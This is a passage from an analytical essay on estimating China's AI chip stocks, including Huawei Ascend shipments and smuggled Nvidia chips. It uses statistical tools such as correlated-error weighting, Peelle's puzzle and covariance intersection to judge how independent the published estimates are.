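IDC's next report, which Reuters saw, covers the first half of 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) repeats its figures: Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and Nvidia shipped 678,000. The market shares in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) come from the same report, so they are not independent confirmation. If IDC counted in the same way throughout, Huawei shipped around 500,000 chips in the second half of 2025. That fits Bloomberg's account that Huawei struggled for much of the year and improved its output over the summer.

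The 2026 figures fit SemiAnalysis's estimates less well. Patel and colleagues expected that, without more foreign memory, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 and Huawei would not reach 1 million. IDC estimates that Huawei shipped 572,000 in six months. Stockpiled or smuggled memory, a different mix of chips or IDC's wider scope could explain the difference, but the difference is a reason not to treat SemiAnalysis's other Huawei figures as settled.

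Huawei itself has offered a ranking but no count. In autumn 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relied on The Register. IDC's first-half figures show Nvidia ahead, but Xu may have meant more recent months or a different measure, such as revenue.

### The spread and Epoch's interval

Epoch AI used these estimates to settle on about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The top of the interval is 1.4 times the bottom. Among the estimates that can be converted to H100-equivalents, the highest is at least 3.5 times the lowest, and only SemiAnalysis's falls inside the interval.

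Some of this narrowing is reasonable. The *Financial Times* figure was a plan from early in the year, and the Commerce Department probably used a narrower definition. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis because it published far more detail and knows the semiconductor industry better. IDC's later total also fits Epoch's 800,000 chips better than it fits Bernstein's 700,000.

Bernstein's estimate is harder to set aside. Most of the gap between its 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's 560,000 comes from the mix of chips, and IDC's total isn't broken down by chip. IDC's 812,000 Ascends equal about 455,000 H100-equivalents if split evenly between the two chips, and 566,000 with SemiAnalysis's split. If Bernstein's estimate has a one-in-four chance of being the better one, and the same percentage uncertainty as Epoch's, the 90% interval runs from about 360,000 to 610,000.

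Epoch's interval for Huawei is also about as narrow, in percentage terms, as its interval for Nvidia's B300s in a single quarter. The B300 estimate starts from audited revenue, while the number of 910Cs comes mainly from one research firm. Epoch is right to warn against taking the Huawei ranges too literally.

### Two claims before the Iraq war

Official inquiries have traced some circular reporting much further than anyone can trace the Huawei figures, because investigators could read the secret files. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. In its 2005 report, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that virtually all the information came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed its accounts to the US Defense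 Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA could not interview him until March 2004, and concluded that he had made the story up. (Deliberate falsification is a larger problem when a treaty party controls the data, as a later section explains.)

The roughly one hundred reports from Curveball, an Iraqi informant, amounted to a single source. Analysts knew the reports all came from him, but they thought other people had confirmed his account. When Secretary of State Colin Powell described Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited an eyewitness, who was Curveball, and three other sources. A US commission later found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified one of those three, a defector linked to an Iraqi exile group, as a fabricator in May 2002, but the people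 using his reports never received the warning.

The second claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that between October 2001 and March 2002 a foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA three reports about a sale. In October 2002 a journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents describing the deal. The documents could have been mistaken for confirmation of the earlier reports, but the International Atomic Energy Agency found in March 2003 that they were forgeries. The Silberman–Robb commission reported that the CIA then traced the foreign service's reports to the same forged papers.

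Britain maintained that it had other evidence. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence accepted this and judged the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa to be well founded, since the British assessment did not depend on the forgeries. Outsiders cannot check how independent the British sources were, because most of that evidence is still secret.

### Carbon dioxide inventories

Estimates can share sources even when nothing is leaked or secret. Several organisations publish estimates of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, including the International Energy Agency, the US Energy Information Administration and the European Commission's EDGAR project. Robbie Andrew compared them in *A comparison of estimates of global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil carbon sources*, published in *Earth System Science Data* in 2020. Much of the disagreement came from differences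 in scope, such as whether a dataset included cement emissions. After simple adjustments for scope, the global estimates were within about 5 percent of each other.

That 5 percent mostly measures differences in how the organisations process energy data. EDGAR uses the IEA's energy statistics, other datasets use those of the United Nations or BP, and all of these statistics come largely from national governments. If a government undercounts the coal its country burns, most of the inventories will be too low. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that China had revised its statistics and had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than it had disclosed. Comparing inventories built on the old statistics would not have revealed the undercount.

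Andrew warns that a wide range of estimates doesn't prove large uncertainty, because the estimates may differ in scope. The Huawei estimates also need adjusting for scope before anyone compares them. Even after that adjustment, a narrow range wouldn't prove that the uncertainty is small.

### How to detect copying

A shared mistake is the best evidence of copying, because independent sources may agree on a correct figure but are unlikely to make the same error. TechPowerUp printed Huawei's planned 910C output as "100,00", with a zero missing, and the same misprint appears in the copy of the article on TechPowerUp's forum. Differences in detail are evidence against copying. Mizuho probably did not take its 910C yield figure of about 30 percent from the *Financial Times*, which had reported nearly 40 percent a few months earlier.

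A correct figure can also contain evidence of its source. IDC puts the Chinese chip designer Cambricon's 2025 shipments at around 116,000 cards. The company's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units, but Epoch AI calculates that about 7,200 of those were small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves 110,232. IDC's figure is closer to the unadjusted total, so IDC may have started from the company's own number. But its figure is only 5 percent above the adjusted total, which is too small a difference to be sure.

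When the original source is confidential, a shared mistake shows that estimates have a common origin but doesn't identify it. If two banks give the same wrong number, one may have copied the other, or both may have talked to the same Huawei manager. If they rounded the manager's wrong number differently, readers might not notice the link.

Matching round numbers are weaker evidence of copying than matching precise ones. If a second firm also published 653,000 910Cs, copying would be the obvious explanation. Bernstein and Mizuho both estimated about 700,000 Ascends for 2025, but they could have matched without copying, because an analyst who rounds to the nearest 100,000 has only a few plausible numbers to choose from. Rounding can also hide a shared source. One insider's "300,000 or a bit more" could appear as 300,000 in one article and 350,000 in another.

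The order of publication can rule out some directions of copying. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than 800,000 appeared months before SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and a year before IDC's 812,000. SemiAnalysis and IDC could have used the newspaper's figure, but the newspaper could not have taken its figure from either of their publications. It could still have got the number privately from one of the firms. Banks and research firms send notes to paying clients before journalists see them, and a confidential source can brief several people over many months, so the figures may have spread in a different order from the one in which they were published.

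Computer scientists have turned the idea of shared mistakes into an algorithm. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published it in 2009 in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, for websites that list facts about the same things. Suppose each site is wrong about a fraction ε of the items, each item has n equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies a fraction c of its entries. With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the chance that two sites give the same wrong answer is:

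if they are independent: ε² ÷ n = 0.2² ÷ 10 = 0.4%

if one copies the other: cε + (1 − c)ε² ÷ n = 0.16 + 0.0008 ≈ 16%

A shared wrong answer is therefore about 40 times likelier under copying. The table gives the same comparison for the other outcomes.

| The two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Odds of copying change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 64% | 77% | × 1.2 |
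| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | × 0.2 |

If the chance of copying starts at 20 percent, it rises to 91 percent after one shared wrong answer but only to 23 percent after one shared correct answer.

The algorithm has no list of correct answers, so it works in rounds. It estimates the true answers by a vote, uses them to estimate which sources copy from others, gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers, and votes again until the results stop changing. In the paper's opening example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong, because the copiers outvote the sources that were right.

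The algorithm needs many items that the sources have in common, but analysts publish only a few numbers about Huawei. Those numbers are also rounded and often wrong. If half of all estimates are wrong and there are only four plausible wrong values, a shared wrong answer raises the odds that one source copied another by a factor of about 7 instead of 40.

Confidential sources cause a worse problem. If every outlet repeats the same insider's false number and nobody publishes a different one, the algorithm treats that number as true. It then counts each pair of outlets as sharing a correct answer, which is hardly any evidence of copying.

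## How much agreement between estimates is worth

A second estimate whose error is partly shared with the first is worth more than a copy but less than an independent estimate. If the correlation between the errors is known, or an analyst is willing to assume one, a few formulas give the value of each additional estimate. (The next section deals with unknown correlations.)

### The effective number of estimates

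Suppose n analysts estimate the same chip stock. Each estimate is uncertain by r, and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then follows the formula given earlier for a total of n quarters:

uncertainty of the average = r × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of m independent estimates is uncertain by r ÷ √m. The effective number of estimates is the value of m that makes the two uncertainties equal. Squaring both and dividing by r² gives:

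1/m = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. As the number of estimates grows, this figure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.6 even a thousand estimates are worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation | 2 estimates | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
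| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low".

The ceiling applies only to more estimates of the same sort. Adding a sixth analyst to the five above raises the effective number from 1.47 to 1.50, while adding an independent estimate of equal quality would raise it to 2.47. Even one with twice the uncertainty would add 0.25, bringing the total to 1.72, which is more than any number of analysts like the original five could reach. An analyst with time for one more estimate would therefore do better to look for a different kind of evidence, even if it is cruder.

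The more correlated the errors are, the more the spread of the estimates understates their uncertainty. If the five estimates are each uncertain by 20 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their spread reflects only the errors they don't share, which are 20 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 13 percent. Dividing 13 by √5 would suggest that the average is uncertain by 6 percent, when the correct figure is 16 percent.

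None of these formulas contains the estimates' values. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) makes the same point about physics: the information in a set of measurements depends on their errors and correlations, not on the measured values. Five estimates that match exactly are no more precise than five that differ by the expected amount. Agreement can only support the claim that the stated errors are large enough, and only for errors that aren't shared by all five.

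### Two estimates of unequal quality

A plain average is wasteful if one estimate is better than the other. The best linear unbiased combination is the weighted average with the smallest variance, provided that the weights add up to 1 and neither estimate is wrong on average. For two estimates A and B with standard deviations a and b, the variance at weight w on A is:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

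Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weights:

weight of A = (b² − ρab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab)

weight of B = (a² − ρab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab)

The variance of the combination is then:

a²b²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab)

The table gives the results when A is uncertain by 10 percent and B by 20 percent.

| Correlation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
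| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 7.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 2.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, B adds no precision. Comparing the two estimates can still reveal a mistake, because their difference should have a standard deviation of about 17 percent. If they differed by 50 percent, at least one of the stated errors would probably be wrong.

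The combined uncertainty falls again when the correlation rises above 0.5. An analyst who assumes a very high correlation to be cautious will therefore publish a range that is too narrow. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.9 and uses the weights in the table, but the true correlation is 0.5. The formula gives an uncertainty of 7.4 percent, but the actual uncertainty is 14 percent. Using A alone would have given 10 percent whatever the correlation.

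### Why weights become negative

A negative weight can correct for an error that both estimates share. Suppose A is 1 million chips, give or take 100,000, and B is 1.1 million, give or take 200,000. If their errors were perfectly correlated, B's error would always be twice A's. B could then exceed A by 100,000 only if A were 100,000 too high and B 200,000 too high, so the true number would be 900,000. The formula gives the same answer, 2 × 1 million − 1 × 1.1 million. At a correlation of 0.9, the reasoning is less certain and the combined estimate is 943,000, still below both A and B.

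As Valassi and Chierici explain, B helps here by revealing an error that also affects A, not by adding knowledge of its own. This works only because the shared error affects B more strongly. With two estimates, the less precise one gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In this example, that ratio is 0.5.

If the shared error is the same size in both estimates, the weights can't become negative. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) describes a simple way to combine such estimates: set the shared error aside, weight each estimate according to its unshared error, and add the shared variance back at the end. In this case, the cautious choice is to treat any error that might be shared as shared.

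Estimates of chip stocks can violate this condition when one analyst relies on a doubtful price more heavily than another. Suppose the price contributes 8 percent to A's uncertainty and 16 percent to B's, and their independent errors contribute 6 and 12 percent. The totals are again 10 and 20 percent, and the correlation is 0.64. The best weights are 1.11 and −0.11, but they reduce the uncertainty only from 10 to 9.8 percent, and they will be wrong if the correlation is wrong.

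When nobody can measure the correlations properly, Valassi and Chierici suggest either lowering them until the combined uncertainty is as large as possible or dropping some of the estimates. If the best combination of two estimates gives one of them a negative weight, both methods amount to using the better estimate alone.

### Peelle's puzzle

Negative weights can also come from a mistake in setting up the problem. In 1987 R. W. Peelle, a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, circulated an example that nuclear physicists still discuss. Two measurements of the same quantity give 1.5 and 1.0. Each has an error of its own of 10 percent, and they share an error of 20 percent. The standard calculation takes these percentages of each measured value:

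variance of the 1.5 measurement = 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.1125

variance of the 1.0 measurement = 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05

covariance = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

The higher measurement then gets a weight of −0.24 and the lower one 1.24, so the combined value is 0.88, give or take 0.22. For two counts of the same chip, 1.5 million and 1 million, both based on a price that is uncertain by 20 percent, the same calculation would give 880,000 chips.

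The calculation treats the shared error as 0.30 for one measurement and 0.20 for the other. But an instrument that reads a fifth too high multiplies the same true value by the same factor both times, so the shared error should be the same for both measurements. The measurements differ because of their own separate errors. Neudecker, Frühwirth and Leeb (2012), in *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle*, attribute the strange result to this faulty covariance.

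Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, gives a formula that makes the effect easy to see:

combined value = M ÷ (1 + s²H)

M, the average weighted by the measurements' own errors, is 1.15, and s, the shared error, is 0.2. H is the squared difference between the measurements divided by the sum of their own variances, which is 0.5² ÷ (0.15² + 0.10²), or about 7.7. Dividing M by 1 + s²H, or 1.31, gives 0.88. The more the measurements disagree, the lower the result, even though their disagreement doesn't indicate whether the true value is high or low.

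M is itself too low because ten percent of 1.0 is less than ten percent of 1.5, so the lower measurement appears more precise and gets more weight. Grosskopf, Vander Wiel and Neudecker (2024), in *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle and D'Agostini Bias*, found that additional measurements drive the estimate towards zero if analysts handle a shared percentage error in this way. Even a shared error of 0.42 percent put their fit to measurements of neutrons from plutonium fission 0.7 percent below the data.

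The usual remedy is to apply the percentage errors to a common estimate instead of to each measurement. An analyst starts with a rough value, uses it to calculate the errors, combines the measurements, and repeats with the new value until it stops changing. In Peelle's example both measurements then have the same errors and equal weights, and the answer is 1.25, give or take 0.27. For chip counts, combining logarithms is simpler because it turns percentage errors into fixed amounts. The result is the geometric mean, which is about 1.22 million chips in the example above.

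The answer of 0.88 can be correct in other circumstances. In *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution*, Hanson, Kawano and Talou (2004) describe an experiment in which background radiation rises steadily and physicists subtract an estimate of it from each measurement. If the background is 1.5 times as strong during one measurement as during the other, the error in estimating it is also 1.5 times as large. A high value for that measurement is then a sign that they subtracted too little from both. Before using any formula, an analyst has to know whether the shared error multiplies the quantity or adds to it. Hanson and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't know should average the probability distributions from both explanations, which gives 1.04, give or take 0.30.

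### Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are a good test of these ideas because the two kinds of evidence about them are quite different and both weak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of China's.

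Epoch AI produced this figure by blending two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The diversion estimate counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the resale estimate counts chips for sale on China's grey market. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then offered for resale, so the two estimates should agree.

#### Diversion

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch converts into 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 come from chips that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported but apparently did not have in its data centres. The Megaspeed case was still unproven in November 2026, when Grunewald (2026) wrote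 only that the company may have smuggled some chips (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch allows for between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips having reached China.

Epoch AI discounts the alleged number of smuggled chips for false reports and failed deliveries, then divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. For example, if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 520,000. Epoch's central detection rate is 25 percent, partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion. Its 90 percent interval for the rate is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

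#### Resale

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then allows for chips that bypass vendors:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

If 75 vendors each sold 2,000 chips and together handled 82 percent of the trade, for example, smugglers would have brought in about 183,000 chips. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. The 2025 range is wider because journalists published fewer counts that year. A typical vendor's sales could be from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

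With such a wide range, it matters a great deal whether the vendors' errors are shared. Suppose each vendor's sales follow a lognormal distribution with that range. If a simulation draws sales separately for each of 75 vendors, the errors nearly cancel, and average sales are uncertain by only about 16%. If it uses a single draw for all of them, the 90% interval for average sales runs from about 280 to 8,600 chips. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically narrow and the second unrealistically wide, so it combines a shock common to all vendors with individual variation.

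Epoch had a similar problem with time periods. It split 2025 into three because the US restriction on Nvidia's H20 from April to July probably increased smuggling. Separate random draws for each period would have made the range for 2025 narrower than the range for 2024 merely because the year was divided. Epoch therefore multiplied the estimates for all three periods by the same random yearly shock, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale, or a factor of about 1.65 in either direction.

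The reason for the yearly shock is sound, but Epoch chose its size to make the spread for 2025 match the spread for 2024, not on evidence about the market. If journalists learned less about vendors in 2025, as the wider range for the number of vendors suggests, the uncertainty should perhaps have been larger than in 2024. The resale estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

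### Does the blend assume independence?

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. It notes that averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median and narrows the interval. It doesn't publish the weights in the text or give a correlation between the two estimates.

The following calculation, which is not Epoch's, represents each side by a lognormal distribution with Epoch's median and approximately Epoch's range. The weights of 60 percent for diversion and 40 percent for resale are assumptions.

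| Correlation between the two sides | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| 0.5 | 630,000 | 240,000–1.7 million |
| 1 | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| Epoch's published blend | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Drawing the two sides independently nearly reproduces the published figures, so Epoch probably drew them that way or nearly so. On a logarithmic scale, the published interval is about as narrow as one from combining 1.6 independent estimates, each as good as the diversion estimate. Because the weights are fixed and positive, a higher correlation always widens the interval, so full dependence is the most cautious assumption here, unlike in the example with negative weights.

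The correlation also affects the central estimate. Lognormal distributions have long upper tails, so the average of a very high draw from one estimate and an ordinary draw from the other is still high. This raises the median by about 60,000 H100-equivalents if the draws are independent, and not at all if they are fully dependent.

Five cases appear in Epoch AI's lists for both diversion and resale: a Shenzhen merchant, a college student, and dealers identified as Leslie Zhou, William and Mike. They account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the diversion list. There may be a larger overlap. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips during the H20 restriction, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch can't tell how many of those chips were also in the Supermicro indictment.

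Each estimate is supposed to cover all the chips, so counting the same chips in both isn't itself a mistake, but an error that enters both is a problem. If a dealer exaggerated an order to a reporter, for example, both estimates could be too high. An error in the share of B200s would also affect both, because a B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the largest smugglers avoid both prosecutors and reporters, both estimates are too low. The same researcher also set the ranges for both estimates, expecting them to roughly agree, which could have unintentionally brought them closer together.

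However, the inputs with the widest ranges are largely separate. The diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, and the resale estimate depends mostly on the number of vendors and their sales. Someone who overestimates the detection rate has no particular reason to underestimate vendors' sales. A correlation of a few tenths therefore seems more plausible than one near 1, and the correct interval is probably closer to Epoch's than to the fully dependent one. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 260,000 to 1.6 million. The choice of correlation is only a judgement, because nobody knows the true amount of smuggling for any year or can check whether the two methods err in the same direction.

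The difference matters most at the low end. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the calculation above, the chance that the total is lower is about 6 percent if the two sides are independent and 16 percent if they are fully dependent. With the diversion estimate alone, it is about 20 percent.

### What CNAS and ChinaTalk add

Two other public estimates are broadly consistent with Epoch's, but they are based on much of the same evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) draws on reports in six news outlets, including reports of orders worth $120 million and $103 million, which match the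 orders that Epoch lists under William and Leslie Zhou. CNAS also found 132 online listings in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warns that these data are "patchy and likely unreliable".

Epoch took its 2024 vendor numbers and its general range of sales per vendor from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged either one, Epoch's resale estimate is wrong in the same direction. The two 2024 figures are close, at about 136,000 chips for CNAS in Epoch's comparison and 169,000 for Epoch, but their agreement only weakly confirms them.

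The newsletter ChinaTalk relies on CNAS even more directly. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to its own simulated figure of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000. This counts each CNAS chip as one H100-equivalent, but many of the chips are weaker A100s, and Epoch's conversion of the CNAS estimate gives only 103,000 H100-equivalents.

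The ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates also both rely on the Supermicro case. When news of it broke, ChinaTalk raised the bottom of its range for 2025, which moved the median from 240,000 to 312,000. The same case accounts for half of Epoch's diversion list. If prosecutors have overstated the quantity, both estimates are too high.

ChinaTalk gets its range for the two years together, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the low ends and adding the high ends, which treats the two years' errors as fully dependent. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 250,000 to 1.1 million. Some dependence is likely because the 2025 simulation resembles the CNAS model, so ChinaTalk's range is probably a little too wide and Epoch's a little too narrow.

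ChinaTalk draws a stronger conclusion from the agreement between its two estimates of all the AI computing capacity that China can use, including chips it rents abroad. One of its writers added up the supply of chips, while another worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had reached roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk writes that this agreement "suggests we may be on the right track".

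The match between the supply and demand estimates is more a matter of luck than it seems. The supply estimate has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the demand estimate is equally uncertain and independent, the two would fall within 5 percent of each other only about 9 percent of the time, even if both methods are sound. Combining them would narrow the interval to about 2 to 4 million at best, and an exact match would narrow it no more than a difference of typical size would.

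Customs records add more evidence than another simulation based on the CNAS vendor counts would, because they don't rely on reporters' interviews with dealers or on guesses about detection rates. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if customs recorded the higher grey-market prices. The figure covers only one route, and some of the gap may have innocent explanations.

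A more recent claim is much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that analysts put the number of smuggled Nvidia chips at up to 1.5 million. The upper end of Epoch's interval is about 1.1 million when counted in chips instead of H100-equivalents. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025 and the newer figure may include chips smuggled since then.

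## Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

The formulas for combining two chip estimates require the correlation between their errors, which nobody knows for most pairs. Engineers who track vehicles with several sensors have the same problem. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, which produces a combined estimate with an uncertainty large enough for every possible correlation.

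Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulate a car and a truck tracking a van that is about to turn left at a junction. The car and truck keep exchanging estimates of the van's position. Each treats the other's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats information they have already shared. The combined estimate soon looks so precise that new measurements hardly change it, and it overshoots the turn. When they use covariance intersection instead, the combined estimate follows the van. Chip analysts who adjust their figures after reading each other's could become overconfident in the same way.

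### The rule and why it works

Suppose A and B are estimates of the same number, with variances V_A and V_B. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a variance V given by:

1/V = 1/V_A + 1/V_B

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two terms instead of their sum:

1/V = ω/V_A + (1 − ω)/V_B

combined estimate = V × (ωA/V_A + (1 − ω)B/V_B)

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1. The rule amounts to dividing A's variance by ω and B's by 1 − ω, then combining the two estimates as if they were independent. For example, ω = ½ doubles both variances. With several unknowns, the formulas keep the same form, but each variance becomes a covariance matrix, a table with the variance of every unknown and the covariance of every pair.

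An estimate is consistent, or conservative, if its stated variance is at least as large as its average squared error. With several unknowns, the same must hold for every weighted sum of them, such as the sum or difference of two chip counts. Covariance intersection guarantees that if both inputs are consistent, the result is too.

The proof is short. The error of the combined estimate is the sum of a part p that comes from A and a part q that comes from B. For any two numbers p and q, and any ω between 0 and 1:

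(p + q)² ≤ p²/ω + q²/(1 − ω)

This is true because the right side minus the left side equals ((1 − ω)p − ωq)² ÷ (ω(1 − ω)), which cannot be negative. Now p is A's error multiplied by ωV/V_A. If A is consistent, its squared error averages at most V_A, so p²/ω averages at most ωV²/V_A. In the same way, q²/(1 − ω) averages at most (1 − ω)V²/V_B. The average squared error of the combination is therefore at most:

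V² × (ω/V_A + (1 − ω)/V_B) = V² × 1/V = V

The correlation never enters the calculation. With several unknowns, the same argument works for every weighted sum of them.

Covariance intersection gets its name from geometry. An estimate's uncertainty about two unknowns can be drawn as an ellipse. If the correlation were known, the ellipse for the best combination of A and B would lie inside the overlap of their ellipses. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that encloses the whole overlap.

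The guarantee holds for every value of ω, so users choose the one that makes the result most precise. They usually minimise either the sum of the variances or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the area of the ellipse. A poor choice can make the result less precise than one of the estimates alone. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, one estimate has variances of 1 and 1 for two unknowns, and the other has 10 and 0.5. At ω = ½ the combined variances add up to about 2.5, compared with 2 for the first estimate alone. The best weight, about 0.97, lowers the sum only to 1.999.

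### A single chip count gains nothing

For a single unknown quantity, 1/V is a weighted average of 1/V_A and 1/V_B, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the best choice is to put all the weight on the more precise estimate. If A is uncertain by 10 percent and B by 20 percent, the rule keeps A and ignores B. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example with two estimates that both have a variance of 1. Assuming independence would reduce the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

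When the correlation is unknown, no weighted average of A and B is guaranteed to have a smaller standard deviation than A, the more precise estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 1, the standard deviation of any average lies between theirs, so giving B any weight makes the result worse than A alone. The analyst also cannot rule out that B is a copy of A with extra mistakes. By the same reasoning, if several estimates are each uncertain by 20 percent, the analyst cannot claim an uncertainty below 20 percent for their average, whether there are five estimates or a thousand.

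Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggled chips show how much precision this can lose. Both have very lopsided ranges, so it makes sense to apply the rule to their logarithms. The diversion estimate is slightly more precise than the resale estimate, so the rule keeps it unchanged, at 530,000 H100-equivalents with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's blend of the two had a higher low end, at 290,000.

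The rule can also make a series of estimates jump. Suppose one analyst puts a chip stock at 1 million, give or take 19 percent, and another puts it at 1.3 million, give or take 20 percent. The rule gives 1 million. If the first analyst widens the range to 21 percent next quarter, the published figure rises by 300,000 even though no chips have been made. Forsling and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest other criteria for choosing ω. Keeping ω at ½ would avoid the jump and give a stated variance between those of the two inputs.

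### Two chip generations

A second source can help when there are several unknowns. Suppose A and B both estimate how many Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia sold in a year. A estimates the total well but the mix poorly. In units of 100,000 chips, its errors have a variance of 1 for the total and 9 for the difference between the two generations, or standard deviations of 100,000 and 300,000 chips. B's errors have a variance of 9 for the total and 1 for the difference. Within each estimate, the errors in the total and the difference are uncorrelated.

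Treating A and B as independent gives the same variance for the total and for the difference:

1 ÷ (1/1 + 1/9) = 0.9

The example is symmetrical, so the best weight for covariance intersection is ½, and the variance of each is:

1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/9) = 1.8

The variances of each estimate add up to 10, and covariance intersection reduces that sum to 3.6 even though the correlation is unknown. This is possible because B is more precise than A about the difference, so it can't be a worse copy of A. Forsling and colleagues find that the rule generally works best when each estimate is precise where the other is imprecise.

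The table converts these variances into standard deviations. The last column counts a Hopper as 1 H100-equivalent and a Blackwell as 2.5.

| Method | Total chips | Difference | Each generation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100,000 | 300,000 | 158,000 | 285,000 |
| B alone | 300,000 | 100,000 | 158,000 | 530,000 |
| Covariance intersection, ω = ½ | 134,000 | 134,000 | 95,000 | 255,000 |
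| Treated as independent | 95,000 | 95,000 | 67,000 | 181,000 |

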